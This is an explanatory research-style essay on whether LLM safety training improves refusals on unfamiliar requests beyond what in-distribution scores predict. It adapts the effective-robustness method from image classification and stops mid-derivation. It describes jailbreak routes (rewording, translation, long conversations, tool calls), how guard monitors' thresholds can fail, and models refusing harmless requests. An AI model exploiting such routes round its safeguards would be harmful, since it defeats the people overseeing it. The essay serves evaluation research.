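# Whether safety training yields effective robustness or only better in-distribution scores

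## Safety training, its tests and the shift between them

Safety training aims to stop a language model from helping with harmful requests or taking harmful actions of its own. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers judge it mostly by testing how often the model declines harmful requests.

Suppose a model refuses 60 out of 100 harmful requests of a familiar kind, such as plainly worded English questions about drugs and weapons. It refuses 40 out of 100 unfamiliar ones, which are in other languages or on topics the developer never thought of. The developer then trains the model on several thousand familiar requests, each paired with a refusal, and tests it on 100 new requests of each kind. The model now refuses 95 of the familiar requests and 55 of the unfamiliar ones, gains of 35 and 15.

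The rise in refusals of unfamiliar requests may follow entirely from the rise on familiar ones, or the training may have added something more. Suppose that other models without this training tend to refuse about 55 unfamiliar requests once they refuse 95 familiar ones. Then the 15 extra refusals could have been predicted from the familiar score alone. If those other models refuse only 45, the training produced 10 refusals that the familiar score does not account for. Researchers who study image classifiers call that surplus *effective robustness*, which is a model's score on unfamiliar data minus the score predicted from its result on familiar data. The question here is whether safety training produces any effective robustness, or only better scores on requests like the ones it used.

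### Distributions and shifts

In statistics, a distribution describes which cases turn up and how often. The questions people type into a chatbot have a different distribution from the prompts in a safety test. Formally, a distribution assigns a probability p(x, y) to each pair of an input x and a right answer y. The survey *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) defines distributional shift as a mismatch between the p(x, y) of the training data and that of the test data.

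Statisticians call a change in the inputs covariate shift when the rule linking inputs to right answers stays the same. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a program learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons. Most of the shifts that matter for safety are roughly of this sort, since a request for help with poisoning somebody deserves the same refusal in Zulu as in English. Label shift is a change in how common each right answer is. For example, half the prompts in a safety test might be harmful, compared with one in ten thousand in ordinary traffic.

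Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the training data or were built to resemble it closely. They are out-of-distribution (OOD) if they differ from the training data in a way the training did not cover. The *Taxonomy* survey reserves "OOD" for inputs that share no semantic content with the training data. Safety researchers mostly use the term more loosely. They need the broader meaning because a translated request has the same content as the original and can still get past safety training.

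Whether a test is in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on what the model was trained on. A new jailbreak, meaning a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, is OOD until the model is trained against it. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, point out that developers of production systems continuously train against known jailbreaks, which makes it hard to find a truly unfamiliar test for a commercial model. Companies also limit what they disclose about their training data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*), so an outsider often cannot tell whether a published score came from an ID or an OOD test.

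The gap between training and test prompts can be measured when the training data is available. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures the shift in topic by sorting every prompt by type of harm. The types that each account for less than 5% of the training prompts together make up 14% of the training set and 39% of the test prompts. Malware and cyberattacks alone rise from 2.1% of the training prompts to 11.8% of the test prompts. The paper also uses a classifier to distinguish training prompts from test prompts. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and a score near 0.5 is expected if both sets come from the same distribution. The classifier scores 0.964 to 0.998 on the three test sets, against 0.503 when both samples come from the training data. These scores show that the prompts differ, but not that the differences affect refusals, since a classifier can also pick up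 on formatting or length.

Rewording a request takes less effort than changing its topic. Bengio and colleagues mention that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get round safety training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain the weakness with two prompts that ask for identical technical details about pyrotechnics. OpenAI's model o3 fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise and refused the other, which is a little more openly suspicious. Its training had taught it to decide whether to refuse based on a prompt's apparent intent, which is easy to change by rewording.

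*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, describes the usual pattern across languages, in which a model refuses a request in English but may answer it after translation, especially into a lower-resource language (one with little text available for training). The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that most studies attribute this to the first stage of training, because safety-relevant knowledge stays concentrated in the languages with the most text.

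Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, observe that most safety training uses short, single-prompt examples, and that even tests with several turns commonly stop at three to ten. Some people, however, talk to a chatbot for months. A long conversation also differs from a series of short ones because earlier warnings and partial concessions stay in the text that the model reads before each reply, and they may make further concessions more likely. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that parts of ChatGPT's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer.

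Models increasingly act through tools. A model can move money, run code or change a record by writing a tool call, a structured command that other software carries out. The harm then lies in the command rather than in what the model tells the user. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests each harmful request once as plain chat, once with tools available, and once with tools and jailbreak-style pressure. It uses twenty fixed rules to check the resulting calls for forbidden actions, such as filling in an approval field with a value that merely asserts a bypass. Training data have lagged behind this kind of use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the environments for harmlessness training were chats without tool calls.

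Deliberate attacks differ from other shifts because the attacker chooses the shift. A user might write in Swahili simply because they speak it, whereas an attacker can try translation, rewording and long conversations until something works. A model's average score on unfamiliar requests is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists an attacker, who needs only one success.

### What the training does

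Refusal training starts from harmful requests paired with refusals or other safe answers, usually mixed with harmless requests and ordinary answers. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make each word of the wanted answer more probable. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The trained model typically responds to harmful requests with a formula, which *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes as a fixed apology followed by a statement of inability. Yuan and colleagues call their method an alternative to refusal training, though it still pairs harmful requests with safe answers. Their grader multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. An answer with helpfulness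 0.9 and safety 0 scores 0, a perfectly safe but curt refusal might score 0.2, and a safe answer with useful alternatives might score 0.7.

In adversarial training, an algorithm searches, for each example, for a change that makes the model fail. The change may be characters at the end of the prompt, a rewritten request, or a small shift in the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed example. Formally, it looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over examples (x, y), of max L(θ; x + δ, y), where L is the error, δ is the change, and the maximum is taken over a set Δ of permitted changes. When the change is to the activations, δ is added inside the model instead of to x. The choice of Δ matters because training does not cover attacks outside it.

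Fine-tuning a monitor does not change the model it monitors. A monitor is a separate classifier that reads a model's inputs, outputs or activations and flags the unsafe ones. A guard model is a monitor that developers make by fine-tuning a language model on conversations labeled safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues, for instance, add a small output layer to a pretrained language model and train the whole to predict the label. The resulting guard model gives each conversation a probability of being unsafe, and someone must choose the threshold above which the system blocks the answer or passes it to a reviewer.

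### The scores

The usual score for a model under attack is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. If 200 harmful requests carry a particular jailbreak and 30 get harmful answers, the rate is 15%, and lower is better. The rate means little unless the attack is named, because the same model could have a rate of 2% on plain requests and 60% under a strong jailbreak. For tests across languages, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) recommends also scoring whether the model replies in the language of the prompt.

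A model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing too much. A model that refuses everything has a rate of zero, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) points out that a safety test alone can't distinguish it from a model that refuses selectively. Researchers therefore also measure *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses or a monitor flags. A model that refuses 20 out of 250 harmless requests has an over-refusal rate of 8%. XSTest and OR-Bench are two common test sets for over-refusal. Agents need a similar check, because an agent that rarely calls tools makes few unsafe calls even if its judgement is poor.

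Choosing a monitor's threshold involves the same trade-off. *Recall at a fixed false positive rate* is the share of unsafe conversations a monitor flags when its threshold is set to flag a fixed share of safe ones. For example, if 10 of 1,000 safe conversations score above the threshold, the false positive rate is 1%. If 150 of 200 unsafe conversations score above the same threshold, recall is 75%. Feng and colleagues use a 1% false positive rate for their main results.

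The false positive rate has to be low because most traffic is harmless. If 100 of a million conversations are unsafe, this monitor would catch about 75 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Production guards run at a small false positive rate for this reason, according to *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026). But the 1% rate holds only for safe conversations like the ones used to set the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) therefore tests the threshold separately, by setting it on curated harmless prompts and applying it to real users' prompts. If the false positive rate rises to 5% there, the monitor flags five times as many harmless conversations as its operator planned for, and the operator may be unable to keep the threshold at which recall was measured.

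### What a deployment decision needs

Test requests matter to someone deciding whether to release a model only as a sample of the requests it will later receive. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use and argues that a useful test should reflect the distribution and length of real tasks. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which refuses 95 in 100 familiar requests and 55 in 100 unfamiliar ones, receives 10,000 unfamiliar harmful requests in a month. A manager who had seen only the first score would expect it to comply with about 500 of them, but it would comply with about 4,500.

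Refusing 55 unfamiliar requests instead of 40 is an improvement even if the familiar score fully predicts it, but this kind of improvement is limited. If models that refuse all 100 familiar requests typically refuse 58 unfamiliar ones, more training of the same kind should take this model from 55 to only about 58. Any cheaper method that reached the same familiar score would have done as well. A developer who wants the model to refuse 80 needs a method that raises its unfamiliar score above what the familiar score predicts, and has to know which methods do that before paying for one.

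The prediction matters most for situations nobody tested. Bengio and colleagues argue that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model will fail, so a decision to deploy always rests partly on extrapolation. A measured surplus on translated requests and long conversations would be some reason, though hardly proof, to expect decent behaviour under a third kind of shift. A high score on familiar requests is a much weaker reason, and it can mislead. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios close to a test can suppress the bad behaviour in the test without reducing it much elsewhere. The developer then still has most of the original problem and can no longer rely on that test to detect it.

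## How effective robustness is calculated

A score on unfamiliar data cannot show by itself whether a model is robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two hypothetical image classifiers. The first labels 80% of ordinary test photographs correctly and 75% of the photographs in a shifted test. The second labels 90% and 76% correctly. The second scores higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy fell 14 points under the shift while the first's fell only 5, which cut its lead from ten points to one.

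The size of the drop is also an unreliable measure, because drops tend to shrink as classifiers get better. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing classifiers on rebuilt test sets for two standard image collections. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, the new accuracy was about 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points. A classifier at 85% on the old test would therefore lose about 14 points on the new one, and a classifier at 95% would lose about 7. The formula describes the general trend across classifiers, so the smaller drop is not evidence of special robustness.

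### The baseline curve

Taori and colleagues compare each model with ordinary models that have the same ID score. They collected 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Of these, 78 were "standard" models, whose developers had trained them on the usual ImageNet training set and had not aimed at robustness. The calculation has five steps:

1. Score every model on the ID test and on the OOD test. If the OOD test covers only some of the categories, use only those categories from the ID test, so that both scores measure the same task.
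2. Convert both scores to the logit scale, explained below.
3. Fit a straight line through the standard models only, with the ID score on the horizontal axis and the OOD score on the vertical.
4. Convert the line back to percentages. It becomes a curve, β, which gives an expected OOD score β(x) for any ID score x.
5. Subtract the expected OOD score from the actual one.

Write acc₁(f) for the ID score of a model f and acc₂(f) for its OOD score. Its effective robustness, ρ (rho), is then

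ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

The standard models scatter around ρ = 0 because the line is fitted to them. A model with a ρ of zero can still lose accuracy under the shift. Widely used ImageNet classifiers, for example, lie close to the trend but lose about 11 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test.

### Why the logit scale

The logit of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. It is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80%, 2.94 at 95% and 4.60 at 99%. The logit scale spreads out scores near 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures and covers about the same distance on this scale as going from 50% to 67%.

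A straight line fitted to raw percentages can predict impossible accuracies. The CIFAR-10 formula, for instance, predicts −5% for a classifier that scores 40% on the old test. The logit is unbounded, so predictions from a line on that scale always convert back to between 0 and 100%. Taori and colleagues chose the logit mainly because it gave the best linear fits. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, use the closely related probit scale, which replaces the logit with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. They also found the trends substantially more precise on either scale than with raw percentages.

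*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* also offers a simple model of why the points might line up. Give every classifier a skill s and every image a difficulty τ, and let the probability of a right answer be Φ(s − τ). If difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

On the probit scale this is (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which is linear in skill, s. Probit-scale accuracies on two test sets with different μ and σ are both linear in the same s, so each is a linear function of the other. If both test sets have σ = 1 and one is harder by one unit of difficulty, a classifier that scores 80% on the easier set scores 55% on the harder one, a loss of 25 points. A classifier that scores 95% on the easier set scores 83% on the harder one and loses only 12 points, although both classifiers drop by the same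 amount on the probit scale.

The paper presents this as an illustration and warns against taking it as the true explanation. Miller and colleagues derive a probit line from different assumptions. They treat the two classes of data as round clouds of points and the shift as a change in the clouds' position and size. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) suggests that the good probit fit may be a coincidence, and that a line with one bend may fit more widely. Anyone who applies the method to a new kind of score therefore has to choose the scale empirically, by plotting the models.

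### Relative robustness and an invented safety example

An intervention can put a model above the trend and still make it worse. Taori and colleagues therefore pair ρ with relative robustness, τ (tau; no relation to the difficulty above), the plain change in OOD score. If f′ is the model after the intervention and f is the same model before it,

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

Here is how the two measures would work for safety training. **All the numbers in this example are invented.** The score is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. The ID test uses plainly worded English requests like those in training, and the OOD test uses translated ones. A set of models without the training under study gives the baseline

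logit(OOD) = −0.8 + 0.9 × logit(ID).

The starting model refuses 80% of the ID requests. The logit of 80% is 1.386, so the baseline predicts a logit of −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.386 = 0.448, or 61%, for the translated requests. The model refuses 61% of them, so it is on the trend.

Method A raises the starting model to 95% ID and 85% OOD, a gain of 24 points on translated requests. But the trend predicts 86.4% OOD for a model at 95% ID, so ρ is −1.4 points. The model is slightly less safe on translated requests than the trend predicts from its ID score. Method B raises the same starting model to 90% ID and also to 85% OOD. The trend predicts 76.5% OOD at 90% ID, so ρ is +8.5 points.

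The two results have the same τ and the same OOD score, so the OOD test gives a developer no reason to prefer either model in its current form. Method B's model has more room to improve, though, because its ID score could still rise by ten points. If it reached 95% ID and kept its surplus on the logit scale, it would refuse about 92% of translated requests.

Two more invented outcomes complete the set of possible signs:

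| Result of training | ID | OOD | Trend predicts | ρ | τ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method B | 90% | 85% | 76.5% | +8.5 | +24 | Better on unfamiliar requests, by more than the ID score explains |
| Method A | 95% | 85% | 86.4% | −1.4 | +24 | Better on unfamiliar requests, but no more than the ID score predicts |
| Method C | 60% | 50% | 39.3% | +10.7 | −11 | Above the trend, yet worse on unfamiliar requests than before |
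| Method D | 85% | 55% | 68.2% | −13.2 | −6 | Better on the ID test only, and worse on unfamiliar requests |

Method C's pattern occurs in real experiments. In one test on video frames, image classifiers with adversarial training averaged a ρ of +4.3 points and a τ of −8.5 points. Method D's pattern is the most dangerous for a developer who looks only at ID scores, because those scores rise while the model behaves well less often elsewhere.

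The example started from a model on the trend. If the starting model is already above the trend, ρ after training combines the effect of training with the model's earlier advantage, so the fair measure of the training is the change in ρ. A model at 80% ID and 70% OOD, for instance, is 9 points above the trend. If training takes it to 95% and 88%, its ρ is still positive, at +1.6, but the training has removed most of the original 9-point advantage.

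The method also works for attack success rates, because the logit of a failure rate is the negative of the logit of the corresponding success rate. The slope of the fitted line stays the same, but a negative ρ now indicates a good result.

Scores close to 100% cause more difficulty. At 99% ID, the invented baseline predicts 96.6% OOD, so no model there can have a ρ above 3.4 points. Reporting the surplus in logit or probit units instead of percentage points helps with this ceiling, but not with perfect scores, because a model that refuses every ID request has no finite logit or probit.

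### The simple ratio

Some researchers divide the OOD score by the ID score instead. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) reports both this ratio and effective robustness for a set of image models and finds that they lead to similar conclusions. But the two measures can disagree. On the invented baseline, the ratio rises from 0.76 at 80% ID to 0.91 at 95% ID, so a model that only moves along the trend appears to become more robust.

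*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) shows that the two measures can give opposite results. The paper calls the ratio "effective robustness" and notes that this conflicts with the older definition. Across fifteen image models that stopped training at different times, the ratio had a correlation of +0.978 with training time. When Ponnock recalculated the results as surpluses over a fitted trend, the correlation was negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on the models in the baseline. The longer-trained models did gain OOD accuracy, but less than their ID gains predicted. Readers therefore have to check which quantity a paper reports as effective robustness.

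### Models with different training data

The calculation assumes that the ID test is in-distribution for every model. This was reasonable when nearly all image classifiers trained on ImageNet, but it became a problem with CLIP models, which learn by matching images to captions from the web and can then sort photographs into categories they never trained on. Several studies scored such models with ImageNet as the ID test and found unusually high effective robustness.

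Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, tested this by changing the ID test. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned images. The models and the OOD test, a rebuilt version of the ImageNet test, stayed the same. With ImageNet as the ID test, the YFCC models mostly had higher OOD scores than ImageNet models with similar ID scores. With held-out YFCC images as the ID test, the ImageNet models mostly had the advantage. Each group does comparatively badly on the ID test that does not match its training data, which lowers its expected OOD score, so its actual OOD score exceeds the expected one.

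Their correction is to predict the OOD score from both ID scores at once. With x and y as the two scores, the baseline becomes

logit(OOD) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b,

where the fit determines w₁, w₂ and b. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line, and ρ is the distance above it after conversion back to percentages. To pin down the plane, Shi and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of the two data sources in various proportions.

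In a comparison between ImageNet and LAION, another collection of captioned images, the correction removed the whole effect. LAION models had an average ρ of +5.96 points over four OOD tests when ImageNet was the only ID test, and 0.00 when both ID tests were used.

The same thing could happen with refusals. Suppose a model trained on requests in many languages refuses 80% of English requests, 95% of requests in its other training languages, and 75% of harmful requests that come late in a long conversation. If the baseline from the earlier example also held for long conversations, it would predict 61% from the English score, and the model would be 14 points above the trend. A baseline that uses both ID scores, with weights of 0.5 each and b = −1, would predict 76%, which is 1 point higher than the model's score.

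Adding an ID score can never worsen the baseline's fit to the models used to calculate it, so a better fit to those models is weak evidence for the change. Results for models outside the fit are more convincing. With the extra score, the average prediction error for downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION fell from 22.6 points to 2.6. For LAION models that Shi and colleagues trained further on ImageNet, however, the error on a test of sketches rose from 4.8 points to 7.5.

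Researchers can also reasonably disagree about what to correct for. Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge the result but keep ImageNet as their only reference, because they want to know how models cope with shifts away from ImageNet. By that standard, CLIP models plainly do better. Someone deciding whether to pay for more varied training data should probably also use only ImageNet, since the data is the intervention and a baseline that includes a score on similar data will already include its benefit. The second ID score is needed to test whether a training method adds anything beyond its data.

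The correction requires knowing what data every model was trained on, which Shi and colleagues list as a limitation. This requirement mostly rules out the correction for commercial language models.

### Comparison at equal ID score

A simpler design avoids the baseline altogether. Find two models with the same ID score, one with the intervention and one without, and compare their OOD scores. If both score x on the ID test, the same β(x) comes off both OOD scores, and

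ρ(f) − ρ(g) = acc₂(f) − acc₂(g).

The difference does not depend on the shape of the curve. It is meaningful even when OOD scores follow no trend, although the result for one pair of models is then little guide to the results for other pairs. To check method B from the invented example, a developer could save copies of the model during ordinary refusal training, pick the one that refuses 90% of ID requests, and see whether it refuses about 76% or about 85% of the translated requests.

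Ponnock ran this kind of comparison on small image classifiers. Some started from the weights of an already trained "teacher" model. Others started from random weights and learned to copy only the teacher's attention maps, which determine what parts of an image the model combines. At the end of training, the copying models had lower ratios of OOD to ID accuracy in all three repetitions, by 0.058, 0.032 and 0.018. But they had stopped at lower ID accuracies because an automatic rule ended their training early. Ponnock had saved each model every five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and could pair models at matching ID accuracy. At about 88%, the highest level both kinds reached, the gaps were +0.004, −0.003 and +0.005, so most of the apparent weakness came from unfinished training.

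The pairs at lower accuracies gave much less consistent results. Three copying models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, had ratios from 0.437 to 0.480 at almost the same ID accuracy of about 82%. That spread is larger than most effects one would hope to detect, so a single matched pair is weak evidence. The ID accuracies also have to match closely. One pair missed its target by 0.54 percentage points, which Ponnock estimates alone shifted the gap by about 0.6 points. Models with equal ID scores can still differ in ways that affect the ratio. Two versions of one classifier, both at about 87% ID accuracy, differed by 2 points in the ratio because one was partway through its training schedule and the other had finished.

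The design also requires some models with and without the intervention to have similar in-distribution scores. If every model with the intervention refuses 99% of familiar requests and no model without it refuses more than 90%, no models can be matched. Comparing them then requires extrapolating a fitted trend beyond the scores of the models used to fit it.

### How errors carry over into ρ

Effective robustness is calculated from the model's OOD score, its ID score and the position of the baseline. All three are uncertain, so the error in effective robustness is usually larger than the error in either score.

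If method B's scores of 90% ID and 85% OOD each come from a test of 200 requests, the usual 95% margin of error is about ±4.2 points for the ID score and ±4.9 for the OOD score. Near 90% ID, each extra point of ID score raises the baseline's expected OOD score by 1.8 points, so the ±4.2 becomes ±7.5. If the two errors are independent, they combine to about ±9, so the surplus of 8.5 points could be sampling error. With 2,000 requests in each test, the combined margin falls to ±2.8, and the surplus is clearly larger than that.

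Perfect scores are also uncertain. A model that refuses 200 out of 200 requests has a 95% interval from about 98.2% to 100% by the Clopper–Pearson method, which works directly from the binomial distribution. Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues both use this method. On the invented baseline, the expected OOD score could be anywhere from 94% to 100%.

These margins assume that the requests are independent, but safety tests often contain many variants of one request. Two hundred requests made from twenty templates may carry little more information than twenty independent ones. Miller and colleagues simulated a similar problem with images by building a test set from altered copies of a few originals, and the OOD scores varied more from model to model.

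Taori and colleagues estimate the error in the baseline by bootstrapping. They draw models at random from their collection, with repeats allowed, refit the line, and do this 1,000 times to see how much the line moves. Their fits were noisier for one of the two video tests, which has 2,530 images. They attribute this mainly to categories that match ImageNet's poorly, and say the small size of the video tests may also contribute.

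Bootstrapping cannot correct a baseline fitted to models with too narrow a range of ID scores. Suppose that most of the models behind the invented baseline score near 80% ID, and that a line with a slope of 0.7 would fit them about as well as the line with a slope of 0.9. The two lines give the same prediction at 80%, but at 95% the flatter line predicts 82.3% OOD instead of 86.4%, which changes method A's ρ from −1.4 to +2.7. Random error in the ID scores also flattens the fitted line and makes the models at the top look better than they are.

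Ponnock had this problem with real models. Its 24 models had ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%, and the paper acknowledges that they are too few and too alike to determine a trend properly. In one repetition, the gap in surplus between the two kinds of classifier was −0.018 probit units when the baseline included all 24 models and −0.084 when it included a smaller selection. In another repetition, the gap was positive for every selection of baseline models.

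## When in-distribution scores predict out-of-distribution scores

Scoring above the baseline trend is weak evidence of effective robustness unless ordinary models follow that trend closely. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from image classifiers, in research that began as a check on two overused tests.

By 2019, researchers had been tuning classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years, so the rising scores might have reflected adaptation to those particular images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* tested this by repeating the original collection process as closely as possible. For CIFAR-10, the researchers took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that had supplied the old ones, and two graduate students stood in for the original labellers. For the new 10,000-image ImageNet test, they went back to the photo website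 Flickr and had paid online workers pick out photographs that showed each category.

Accuracy fell by about 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the classifiers' ranking hardly changed. The best ImageNet classifier went from 82.9% on the old images to 72.2% on the new ones, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, went from 56.5% to 44.0%. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. If adaptation to the old images had caused the drop, the later and more heavily tuned classifiers should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

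Small choices in collecting the images had a large effect on accuracy. The researchers built three versions of the ImageNet test from one pool of correctly labelled photographs. One version used the photographs that the most workers had picked for each category, and average accuracy on it was 2 points higher than on the original test. Another used photographs that workers had picked as often as the original images, and accuracy on it was 12 points lower. The scores followed a different line on each of the three versions. A baseline fitted on one OOD test therefore can't be reused for another that merely looks similar. For example, two sets of translated harmful requests might need separate baselines if one team kept only the most blatant requests.

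### Thousands of models on one line

Miller and colleagues asked how far such trends extend beyond rebuilt tests. They trained models on data from one source, scored each on held-out data from that source and on a shifted test, and plotted the two scores against each other on the probit scale. The experiments covered more than 3,000 models and 100,000 test evaluations. Older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by its most similar training images, fell on the same lines as neural networks.

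Here are some of their results. R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same categories, images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst-scoring region | 162 | 0.984 |
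| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The differences between these R² values matter more than they seem to. If the OOD scores centre on 50% with a standard deviation of 0.3 probit units, the typical scatter around the line would be less than 1 point at an R² of 0.996 and about 4 points at an R² of 0.881. A score 3 points above the line would therefore be easy to distinguish from the scatter at the higher R², but not at the lower one.

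Standard theory did not predict this regularity. Its guarantees only limit the gap between ID and OOD scores, based on a measure of distance between the two distributions. If that distance is large, a model with 90% ID accuracy could have almost any OOD accuracy.

Ordinary improvements moved models along the line, not off it. Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation and optimisation settings on CIFAR-10. They also scored neural networks after every epoch and trained models on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the training images. In each experiment the models stayed on the original line, with an R² of 0.99. Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its size, which lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a more recent image test, found that larger models did better under gradually increasing distortions, but attributed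 the gain to their higher ID accuracy rather than their number of parameters.

A model can score above the trend line without being any better. Miller and colleagues point out that a classifier which sometimes replaces its normal answer with a random label lands above the trend, though it does worse on both tests. Random refusals can have a similar effect. The invented starting model from the previous section refuses 80% of familiar harmful requests and 61% of translated ones. If we add a rule that refuses half of all requests at random, those rates rise to 90% and 80.5%. The invented baseline predicts 76.5% for translated requests, so the rule adds 4 points of effective robustness while also blocking at least half of all harmless requests. Effective robustness should therefore be reported with an over-refusal score too.

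### Shifts without a line

Miller and colleagues also found shifts where ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy poorly. One example is Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, where the task is to detect tumour tissue. The OOD images come from a hospital not in the training data, and hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The spread remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs, and training on heavily altered copies of the images only reduced it. If a new method scored 20 points above the middle of this range, that would be little evidence that it improved robustness, since some ordinary models score as high.

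Random noise also broke the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel independently, to the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was only 0.44, compared with 0.990 for fog on the same images. Noise looks like the simpler change, so it's hard to guess from a description of a shift whether the pattern will hold.

Norm-bounded adversarial examples are images that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier, with a strict limit on the size of the change. Classifiers with ordinary training have almost no accuracy on them, however good their ID scores, while adversarial training and several other methods raise that accuracy to a useful level. The baseline for ordinary models is therefore nearly flat and close to zero, which makes effective robustness almost equal to OOD accuracy, and the ID score adds little information. The same would be true for a jailbreak that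 worked on every model without special defences.

### Tests made of one model's failures

The relationship between ImageNet and ImageNet-A scores bends sharply at the accuracy of the model used to select ImageNet-A's images. The dataset contains only labelled photographs that this model, a ResNet-50 with about 76% accuracy on ImageNet, got wrong. Classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy scored close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Above the ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues, who reported these results, had to fit separate lines on the two sides of the bend.

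The language test Swag had a similar history. A model must choose a plausible continuation of a situation, and the test's creators filtered out questions that were easy for existing models. The best model scored 59% at publication, against 85% for a human expert. Two months later a new language model, BERT, scored 86%. The test was hard for the models available when it was built, but much less hard in general.

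Safety researchers often build tests by collecting prompts that got past some model's safeguards. That model starts with a score near zero because the test consists of its failures, and models that resemble it will probably do badly too. A model from another developer may look robust mainly because it fails on different prompts.

Measuring a model's improvement only on the requests it failed before training is even more misleading, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of refusing each of 100 harmful requests. A researcher asks each request once, keeps the 40 that get harmful answers, and later asks those 40 again. Even without any training in between, the model will refuse about 24 of them. A developer who had trained the model between the two tests could easily credit the training for the rise from 0% to about 60%.

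Collecting failures from many models doesn't necessarily bring the trend back. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on the examples models most often got wrong, in several image and text collections, had a near-zero correlation with ID accuracy. It would be safer to choose prompts without looking at any model's answers. If a test has to start from failures, the comparison should at least exclude the models that produced them.

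### A model of the line, and what breaks it

Miller and colleagues derive a probit line from a model of round clouds with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each data point x is a list of d numbers. The points of class +1 form a round Gaussian cloud of width σ around a centre μ, and the points of class −1 form the same cloud around −μ. The distribution shift moves the centres to ±(aμ + bu) and changes the width to cσ, where a, b and c are fixed positive numbers and u is a direction chosen at random, independently of the classifiers. A classifier has a list of weights θ and predicts the sign of θ·x, the weighted sum of the numbers in x.

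The weighted sum turns each cloud into a bell curve. For class +1 the curve has its centre at θ·μ and a width of σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The classifier is right whenever the sum falls on the correct side of zero, so its ID accuracy is Φ(m), with

m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

In other words, m is the ID accuracy on the probit scale. Repeating the calculation with the shifted centre and width gives the OOD accuracy on the same scale:

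(a/c) × m + (b/(cσ)) × (θ·u / ‖θ‖).

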